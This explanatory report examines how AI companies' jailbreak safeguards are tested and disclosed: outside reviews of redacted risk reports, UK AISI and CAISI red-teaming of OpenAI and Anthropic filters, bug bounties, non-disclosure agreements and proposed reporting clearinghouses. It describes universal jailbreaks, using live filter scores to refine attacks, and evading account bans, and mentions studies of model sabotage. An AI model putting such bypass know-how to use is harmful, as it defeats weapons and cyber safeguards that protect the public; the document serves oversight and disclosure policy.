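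OpenAI has since disclosed much more, especially in its Astra card, and Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger of AI agents acting without permission inside the companies. xAI did not take part. The report contains little about filters for customers, so it does not answer Stein-Perlman's complaint about Google's biological safeguards.

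### A reviewer who reads the missing passages

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has tried a remedy for redaction in which a company gives an outside reviewer the full text and the reviewer tells the public whether the missing parts change the conclusion. METR first did this in October 2025 for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might itself act in ways that help cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four tests: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text bore on any disagreement between the two organisations.

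METR found the redactions small and justified, and confirmed that the public text marked every one, so readers knew that the other passages were complete. Two pieces of redacted information did matter to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Claude Opus 4 than into earlier models, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the details private but recommended that it tell the public what kind of information they were, and the final version does so. The review changed the report in other ways too. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues with earlier drafts, and had 3 significant and 9 minor issues with the final version.

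METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, was more critical. Anthropic had redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR said one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could publish part of another redacted passage with little downside. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said the redacted text had little effect on this view.

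The more revealing material was outside the redacted passages. METR had asked more than two dozen questions, and it withdrew or downgraded some objections after reading Anthropic's private answers. In one, Anthropic disclosed that its experiments on hidden sabotage had methodological problems. METR made this public but did not review whether Anthropic should have included each such answer in the report. Certifying that redactions are harmless therefore doesn't account for information the company never put in the document, and the 2025 safeguards report may have such gaps too.

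A reviewer can face a problem similar to the one with the contest filters, because the text it reads may differ from what the company publishes. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, from 11 February and 3 March, and promised to update its review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinion.

Anthropic's rules now require outside review in some cases. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February, described the 2025 safeguards report as a "proto-Risk Report" and promised full Risk Reports every three to six months. It now gives legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redaction, and no longer lists preliminary analyses. Reviewers must be given all or nearly all of the text and have no major conflict of interest, but Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require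 such a review.

According to Anthropic's record of changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect some of its directors, has had the power since April 2026 to request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes that the Trust had not requested one for the Risk Report of August 2026, and he thought it should next time. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports but cautioned that they still depended largely on the company's own account.

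None of this has yet tested the May 2025 argument. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports cover sabotage and, in a later review by METR (2026), the automation of AI research. The first review expressly excludes help for novices who want biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) aims outside review at "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up AI research, so a model could be dangerous in biology well before it triggered a review. In the same policy, Anthropic promises filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Outsiders can't hold Anthropic to that promise without knowing how robust the first deployed filters were, and the detailed human testing in the 2025 report was done on different filters.

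## Government testers with inside access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, two government bodies attacked several versions of its filters: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. They had far more information than the contestants had. Both also tested OpenAI's safeguards. The companies described the work on the same day in September 2025, in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*.

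No law required the companies to cooperate. When NIST announced the original American agreements with the two companies, it said the government would give them feedback on possible safety improvements. The testers report a flaw, the company repairs it, and the testers try again. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases, and OpenAI's staff met the British team about once a week. Like the Skipjack reviewers, the testers saw material the public could not, but the testers had months to work with it.

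### What inside access adds

| What the testers received | From whom | How it strengthens a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes of new safeguards | Both | Testers can find flaws before customers rely on the design |
| Versions with all, some or none of the safeguards | Both | Testers can defeat one layer at a time, and measure how much a jailbreak damages the answers |
| Details of the design | Both | Testers can look for gaps between the parts |
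| Detailed content policies | Both | Testers know which answers count as failures |
| Known weaknesses and internal safeguards reports | Anthropic | Testers spend less time rediscovering old problems |
| Live filter scores | Anthropic | Testers can see whether an attack is getting closer to success |
| The monitor's written reasoning | OpenAI | Testers can see why the monitor missed something |
| Accounts exempt from bans | OpenAI | Testers can continue after an attacker would have lost access |

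Live scores help testers see whether they are getting closer to bypassing a filter. If a filter blocks anything that scores 0.50 or more, a user whose rewritten request is blocked again can't tell whether the change helped. A tester who sees the score fall from 0.97 to 0.71 knows that it did and can build on it.

Anthropic also disclosed that government testers had built software that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. That was five months before the institute reported its automated attack on the original Constitutional Classifiers.

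Inside access affects how to interpret test results. If well-informed testers find no jailbreak, that is reassuring, because an outsider with the same skill and time would probably do no better. If they find one, the weakness is real, but an outsider might need much longer to discover it. OpenAI makes this second point about its own results. The point is fair but incomplete, because there are many more outsiders and they can keep trying for years.

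The safeguards reports in the table also matter because Anthropic's public report of May 2025 left readers unable to check whether an attacker really needs weeks of help. Anthropic now says the government teams pointed out where its threat models might need more evidence. So people outside the company have questioned that part of the argument, but Anthropic did not publish what they thought was missing.

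### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as capable enough in biology and chemistry to need stricter safeguards, and did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model in August. UK AISI had begun testing in May, using an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards. OpenAI supplied the biological questions.

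Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports in the product's system card that it patched all seven. By September the institute had submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its filters. Others described flaws in the product's setup that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and that a test of the filters alone would have missed.

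CAISI found two software flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit them, and a shorter test might have ended with that conclusion. After further work, it produced an attack that succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

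The public learned much less than the testers. OpenAI published the number of jailbreaks, the general types of fix and some test scores. In a deliberately difficult test, for example, its slower monitor caught 83.8 per cent of the dangerous conversations, and 64.7 per cent of its flags were correct. It did not publish how long each jailbreak took to find, how many dangerous questions each one worked on, or how useful the answers were. Clymer and colleagues' method of estimating risk requires roughly those figures.

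OpenAI did report the institute's overall opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off "a large number of moderation flags", so a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing.

Without the number of flags, readers can't estimate how many accounts an attacker would need. As an invented example, if developing a jailbreak sets off 200 flags and OpenAI bans an account after ten, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which is inconvenient but feasible. With 20,000 flags, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts. OpenAI tested its enforcement separately by sending two days of red-teaming traffic through the normal process, and its staff banned every active red-teamer. It does not report whether any of them tried to return under a new identity.

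UK AISI's own account gives very little detail. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies gave the institute non-public tools and safeguard details, but refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest, so the public learned the British government's assessment of OpenAI's safeguards from OpenAI. Two weeks later, NIST also referred readers to the companies' posts.

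### Did anyone retest the repairs?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it said it had patched the seven jailbreaks and would share the updated system with the testers. It did not report a government test of the repaired version. Its September account describes repeated cycles of attack and repair through both releases, so the institute must have retested some of the fixes. But OpenAI does not say which version the institute attacked last or how that test turned out, and its description of the final weeks suggests that the testers could still find universal jailbreaks.

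Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, also covers government tests. According to the security firm Penligent, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks and appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

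OpenAI says it retests jailbreaks after mitigating them. Retesting can confirm that a particular attack has stopped working, but it is weaker evidence about variations on the attack, which were the institute's concern. A company checking its own fixes is also less likely to think of those variations than a team that has just broken the system.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI published its own figures in December 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

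The best-known figure compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

Results from two unnamed models don't fully support that description. Readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or two companies had different standards all along. The second possibility is serious because models of roughly the same age can differ widely in how long they take to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Xander Davies said that some of the latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours, depending on the provider.

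The two times also measure different kinds of work. The testers broke the first model with an attack that was already public but had to invent one for the second. Blocking the known attack might have added hours to the first model's time without any deeper improvement. Biology is also among the best-defended subjects. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break for biological questions and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones.

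The progress is still real, and the institute credits it to extra filters, better training and faster repairs. It found little relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and companies that spent more on safeguards generally got better ones. But a customer who reads that one model lasted 30 minutes and another five hours can't tell which is the stronger one, and nobody can compare either time with what the company claimed in its system card. The company with the weak model also escapes public pressure to improve it.

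UK AISI says its report is meant to show broad trends, not to compare models or developers. That is a decent choice, since Davies calls the time to a jailbreak a rough metric, and a ranking based on one team's attempts could easily put companies in the wrong order. Naming a model that takes 10 minutes to break would also show attackers which one to target. That danger shrinks once the company has repaired or withdrawn the model, so the institute could publish names after a delay. It would then have to weigh the benefit of naming models against the risk that an embarrassed company would refuse the next test.

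### How free are the government testers?

That risk exists because access is voluntary. A company can decline a test, offer a shorter one or leave out a product, and the companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to invite testers in. The arrangement is spreading. In May 2026, AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger CAISI. But unless a law makes such tests compulsory, testers depend on the companies' goodwill.

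A second objection is that developers can shape what the public hears. OpenAI supplied test questions, defined misuse through its own policies, and published the institute's conclusions in its own announcement. Nothing suggests that it changed a finding, and the unflattering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results both became public, one of them in OpenAI's own system card. The greater concern is that readers can't know which findings the companies left out.

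OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a trustworthy outside test should disclose, including the system tested, the methods used, the resources available and the checks on the results. By that standard, OpenAI's September 2025 account covers the testers' access well but is poor on the rest. It omits the number of hours the institute spent and the exact versions it attacked.

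UK AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), written under its earlier name. It publishes only some of its results and withholds proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The worry about manipulation is reasonable, because the filters in Young's study did much worse on new prompts than on public ones.

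When a company withholds details of its filter and a government body withholds details of how it tested the filter, readers have to trust both. The institute could reduce the need for trust, without revealing any questions or attacks, by publishing how many hours its testers spent, what access they had and what counted as a successful jailbreak. It did some of this in the Trends Report, where it defined a strong universal jailbreak and gave the time each attack took.

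The institute says that it is not a regulator, does not aim to label any system "safe" and is not responsible for a company's decision to release one. When a company mentions government testing, that is therefore evidence that experts looked for flaws, but not that the government approved the product.

### Testers who work under contract

Private testers can get similar access, as the four firms that attacked Astra did. A firm that works under contract depends on the developer for its fee as well as its access, and usually hopes for more work. OpenAI presents its long relationships with these firms as an advantage, because the firms come to know its policies and safeguards well. That is probably true, but those relationships might also make an outsider doubt the firms' independence.

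The developer often makes the final decision on what counts as a failure. In one exercise for ChatGPT agent, 16 experts with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed each problem or decided, after a manual review, that its policy allowed the content. It does not say how many it fixed and how many it allowed. A government tester that disagrees with such a decision can at least publish its disagreement without losing a fee.

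Outside testers can still have their criticism published. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some but not all layers of the safeguards. It warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could be a single point of failure. It also thought the product was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested. OpenAI published both assessments.

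The results for GPT-5.6 and Astra are hard to compare directly. The government testers found universal jailbreaks in every round for GPT-5.6, while the four private firms found none in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's account of jailbreak testing for Astra does not mention a government team. The private firms may have been less persistent or less skilled, or the criteria may have been stricter, since a jailbreak had to leave the model able to do useful work.

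Astra may also be much harder to break. OpenAI reports that, without the filters, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But OpenAI designed those prompts to defeat earlier models, which gives Astra an advantage. To separate the testers' skill from the model's strength, both groups would have to attack the same version with the same access for the same number of hours.

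## Reporting a jailbreak: disclosure programmes and bug bounties

Researchers with no contract or government post also find jailbreaks and have to decide whom to tell. Posting a jailbreak online warns the public but gives everyone the method before the company can respond. Telling only the company avoids this, but leaves the company to decide alone whether to fix the flaw and whether to tell anyone else. The software industry argued over the same choice for years, and its compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes.

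### How the process works for ordinary software

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the usual order of events when a researcher deals directly with the company that makes the software.

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately.
2. The vendor checks whether the report is correct.
3. If it accepts the report, it plans a repair and sets a timetable.
4. Towards the end of that time, the two sides draft public notices, called advisories, and get the flaw a CVE number, its entry in a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
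5. The vendor gives the patch, or repaired code, privately to other affected companies.
6. On an agreed date, both sides publish their advisories, which describe the flaw and explain how to get the patch.

The embargo is the period of silence before publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps when a vendor doesn't reply or when a flaw affects several companies. It verifies the report, contacts the vendors and manages the timetable. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. If a vendor disputes CERT/CC's assessment, the centre posts the vendor's statement too. The researcher still owns the information and can publish it at any time.

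CERT/CC adopted the 45-day rule in October 2000. Until then, it did not disclose flaws that vendors had left unpatched, Luening (2000) reported for CNET News. Under the rule, the centre disclosed that flaws existed but still declined to publish exploits, saying that they helped few people compared with the number they harmed, as Government Technology reported.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If the vendor meets the 90-day deadline, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the patch. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and found that many fixes took over six months and some never came. By July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws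 with no patch available.

The team argues that even those 95 publications did little harm, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of skilled work, and people who can do it could usually find flaws themselves. This argument is much weaker for jailbreaks, since some of them work for anyone who can copy and paste. So a rule that forced researchers to publish the full method after 90 days would be more dangerous for chatbots than for most software.

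### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of disclosing flaws much earlier but in much less detail. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, promised that the team would not release technical details or attack code before the deadline, and called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". His main aim was to speed up fixes that pass through several companies. For example, a chip maker may fix its driver long before phone makers include the fix in an update.

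Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, also records how many days each repair took. In early November 2026, it listed 44 unrepaired flaws that were within their deadlines and six that were overdue.

Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but objected that a notice that doesn't state a flaw's severity could cause needless panic, and that Google benefits when its team reduces confidence in competitors' products. The first objection still stands, but the list partly answers the second, because five of the six overdue flaws were in Android or Pixel, which are Google's own products.

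A similar list for chatbots could give the product, the general subject (such as biology), the date of the report and the date of the repair. Attackers would learn little from the fact that a jailbreak exists, since OpenAI already says that some probably always will. But if an entry appeared while a newly found universal jailbreak for biology still worked, attackers would know that it was a good time to search for one. A company could avoid most of this risk by adding the entry only after the repair, with a time limit so that an unfinished repair couldn't delay the entry indefinitely.

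The benefit would also be different, since the list would mainly help outsiders see whether the company deals with reports promptly, which they now have to take on trust. An early warning is of little use to most chatbot customers because they have nothing to install after a repair, although businesses that run a downloaded model are an exception.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to handle

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) starts from the fact that people expect machine-learning systems to make some mistakes. Reporting a single email that a spam filter missed is of little use, because the developer will probably just add it to the training data, but a report of an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter is valuable. Someone who receives a jailbreak report must likewise distinguish an isolated bad answer from a repeatable method, and there may be no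 clear line between them.

It is also hard to say when a jailbreak is fixed. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software bug by correcting the faulty lines of code, but a developer may have to retrain or redesign a model to fix a jailbreak. In Anthropic's test of rapid repair, the retrained filter blocked nearly all, but not all, of the later attacks. An agreement that lets a researcher publish "after the fix" therefore needs to say what counts as a fix or set a publication date.

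Once the company has changed the model, outsiders can't reproduce the flaw, because the old version is gone and users often can't tell which version they had. A researcher who waits for the repair may be unable to prove that the jailbreak worked, unless the company confirms it or someone independent saw it before the repair.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, so the finder has to work out which companies to tell. In April 2025, CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks that worked on various companies' chatbots. The established disclosure process can therefore handle at least some jailbreaks.

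Security teams can rate the severity of software flaws with a shared numerical system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. No equivalent covers jailbreaks in general. Anthropic and several partners published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks in 2026, but a company can still decide for itself that a report of a biology jailbreak is minor.

Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure, to address some of these problems. Developers would first document what a model is for and what it should not do, which gives a standard for judging reports. They would extend that scope when unplanned uses of the model became common. Software would help reproduce reports, and an independent panel would settle disputes between finders and developers. The panel seems the most useful part for jailbreaks, because a company that grades reports about its own filter has an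 interest in the result. But the panel would have no power over a company that refused to take part.

In September 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute published principles for programmes that collect "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks and similar methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to:

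- define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success;
- review the safeguards internally and deal with the first weaknesses before inviting the public;
- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number.

The two bodies distinguished bounty programmes from disclosure programmes. They warned that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* also reports their advice that a developer needs mature security management before starting a programme, or it may mishandle the reports. The two bodies left the hardest questions for research, including how to judge severity, how to handle attacks that work on several models, and how public a programme should be.

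### Who accepts jailbreak reports

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the text files in which many websites list a security contact. They found no way to report a vulnerability at 96 of the companies (36 per cent), and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

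The companies that mentioned AI were much more willing to accept reports of some problems than others. Piao and colleagues report that policies accepted reports of attempts to copy a model in 90 per cent of cases, prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, in 71 per cent, and jailbreaks in only 27 per cent. If that last percentage refers to the companies that mentioned AI risks, at most about 13 of the 264 companies invited reports of jailbreaks.

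The sample came from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and includes many sellers of data tools that would be of little help to anyone building a weapon. A missing policy matters less for these sellers than for a company with one of the most capable models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) looked at the leading companies. Rich Barton-Cooper has found and reported jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI. The table gives the arrangements they described in August 2026.

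| Company and subject | Where a report can go | Terms or experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty programme for accepted applicants | Participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even after a fix |
| OpenAI: the same subjects | A bounty programme for accepted applicants | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
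| Anthropic: cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | An unpaid programme open to anyone | No non-disclosure agreement; finders may publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and may tell other companies |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No acknowledgement from the buttons, and no promise of action from the form |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | An automated reply to the one report that Barton-Cooper sent |
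| Meta | No jailbreak channel that they identified | Its vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks |

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, note that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three in its vulnerability programme, sending reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Google has said that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's repair test partly supports them. Even if Google is right about the repair, it could still acknowledge a report. The feedback buttons only let a user complain about one answer, not describe the jailbreak method.

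In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could later help someone prove negligence in court. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect, and an understaffed safety team would explain the automated reply equally well.

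### What the non-disclosure agreements prevent

Anthropic and OpenAI have good reasons for some confidentiality. A jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous until the company blocks it, and the answers it produced remain dangerous afterwards. A company can also argue that a fixed jailbreak may still show attackers where to start, because a variation might work. The AI Security Institute expected that variations might work after OpenAI mitigated the attacks on GPT-5.6. Project Zero publishes details soon after a patch partly because attackers can study the patch and work out the flaw. They can't study a chatbot company's repair in the same way because it stays on the company's servers, so publishing the details would tell them more. Paying for secrecy may also stop jailbreaks from being sold on the black market, a danger Anthropic has mentioned.

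These reasons justify hiding the prompts and the answers, but not obviously the fact that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the company closed it in May. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's confidentiality terms as covering jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's as covering all "findings". A participant who wanted to tell the public only that the filter had failed would apparently need permission. The critics also think the agreements leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company that its model has the same weakness. This is the worst effect, because it could leave that company's users exposed for no security benefit.

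The agreements also limit what the public can learn from a bounty, because when a company announces that nobody won the top prize, the people best placed to question the marking can't speak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a motive to give low grades, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, but they cite no case of a company doing so deliberately. Their complaint that participants can't see the marking rules is stronger. Anthropic has shown that a company can be more open about these rules by giving testers sample questions with their rubrics in later rounds of its invited programme.

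Project Zero discourages vendors from grading reports too low. If a vendor says a report doesn't describe a real flaw and declines to issue a patch, the team publishes the technical details, so the vendor can't call a flaw harmless and also insist on secrecy. For biological jailbreaks, a safer version of this policy would let the finder announce the rejection and describe the result in general terms.

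Strict terms may also drive away good testers. After OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, Hacker News users complained that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their work, and one said that the agreement was "a lot to ask" in their own field. These few comments don't show how many people stayed away. CERT/CC warns from experience that finders who see no responsible route to disclosure often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act.

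Anthropic's cyber programme has looser terms, although a cyber jailbreak can also do serious damage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure after the American government's reported part in the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic could reply that a leaked biological method might contribute to mass deaths and that people can't be protected with a software patch. That would be a fair reason for keeping biological prompts secret for longer. It wouldn't explain why a finder may warn other companies about a cyber jailbreak but isn't clearly allowed to warn them about a biological one.

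Researchers outside the programmes also face a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers usually breaks a company's terms of use. In March 2025, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a proposal by 34 authors that included protection for good-faith researchers. This protection, called a safe harbour, is common in ordinary software security. In July 2026, American, British, Dutch and Japanese security agencies included safe-harbour wording in joint guidance on disclosure programmes, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

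### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to make four changes now. First, non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but finders could tell governments and other affected companies immediately, and could describe the work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Second, each company would publish its rules for grading severity in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally let finders appeal to an independent expert. Third, programmes would run all year and cover both weapons and cyber attacks. Fourth, companies would regularly share jailbreaks and repairs with each other. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement for this among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the public can't see how much they use it.

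The first change looks easy to defend because it keeps secret nearly everything an attacker could use. Publishing the grading rules carries some risk, because rules for biology would have to describe what makes an answer useful to a weapon maker. A company could publish the general rules and show the detailed ones only to vetted testers.

In the longer term, the critics propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks for all the leading companies. It would vet the people who submit them, grade each report by one standard, and tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the companies supply, and release totals for each model. Myers reported in *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* that Longpre's group was discussing a similar body, the Disclosure Coordination Center, with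 possible partners. CERT/CC has done similar work for software since 1988.

A jailbreak clearinghouse might face the problems that Project Zero has seen when reports are shared. By default, the team declines to share its reports with third parties before publication, because it has seen such sharing lead to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. CERT/CC, by contrast, often informs even vendors whose products are not affected. A clearinghouse would also hold working methods for jailbreaking many companies' models in one place, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce the danger by deleting the full prompts once the companies had confirmed receipt, but it could then no longer retest the repairs itself.

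Part of the infrastructure for reporting jailbreaks already exists. On 1 July 2026, researchers released FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. They had first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 questions.

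The reporting tool FLARE-AI first asks a few questions about the kind of problem, then shows only the fields that apply. Six fields are compulsory. The tool produces a report in a standard machine-readable format and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it. The finder can download the report or send it to several recipients at once, which helps when a jailbreak affects many models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

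At its launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could send reports to only a few organisations. It can send them to the system that CERT/CC uses for software flaws. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if they think it worthwhile, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Researchers reporting a jailbreak could therefore get a coordinator and a publication date without waiting for a new institution, but CERT/CC can decline a case and can't make a company fix anything. FLARE-AI also doesn't grade biological answers, so the clearinghouse would need its own specialists to do that.

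In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a confidential exchange for security incidents involving AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). The exchange could help companies learn from each other, but the public would get evidence about safeguards only if the alliance also published results.

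### Totals that a company could publish

A company that keeps every jailbreak secret could still publish the following counts, none of which would tell an attacker how to get past a filter.

| Total | What it would show | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports received, and how many the company confirmed | Whether people are looking, and how often the company agrees with them | A larger prize attracts more reports even if the filter is no weaker |
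| Confirmed jailbreaks at each level of severity | Whether serious failures still occur | The company may choose the grades |
| Typical and longest time to fix | How quickly the company responds, and whether it neglected any report | Blocking one prompt may leave variations working |
| Repaired jailbreaks that later worked again in another form | Whether repairs last | The number depends on how hard anyone tried |
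| Jailbreaks that more than one team found separately | Roughly how many remain undiscovered | Teams may disagree about which jailbreaks are the same |

The first row is the weakest evidence. No reports could mean that the filter is excellent, that nobody tried, or that the terms put people off. To interpret the count, readers would need to know how many people took part and how many hours they spent. The count may also become harder to interpret as attackers and researchers automate their searches, which the AI Security Institute showed in February 2026 to be possible.

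Time to fix is more useful because, together with the number of jailbreaks, it would let outsiders check Anthropic's 2025 estimate that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. If each jailbreak still worked for five days after the report, with no overlaps, 12 in a year would cover about 16% of days, which is within the estimate, but 30 would cover about 41%, which is far above it. This calculation leaves out any time a jailbreak worked before it was reported. It also counts jailbreaks that attackers may never have heard of, so the company would need to state how many had become public.

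Readers can use the last row to estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, with a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a company's own testers find 15 jailbreaks and outsiders find 20, with five in common. The outsiders have found a third of the company's 15. If they have also found a third of all jailbreaks, the total is 60, and 30 remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy ones first. Readers would still learn more from this estimate than from a statement that the company had fixed all 30 known jailbreaks.

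If the company published weekly counts, a rise from zero to one in biology would alert readers to a newly reported jailbreak. The company could instead publish every three months and leave out recent reports of jailbreaks it had not yet fixed, while giving the age of the oldest of these reports. It would also have to state which version of the product each total covered.

If only the company published totals, readers would still have to trust its account of what it received and how it graded the reports. A clearinghouse would have its own record of each submission, so it could publish the same figures without relying on the company, and a finder could check that a particular report was counted.

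## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious a reported jailbreak was, and the company's newest public model, Claude Fable 5, went offline for more than two weeks. The industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, and neither side published enough for outsiders to judge who was right.

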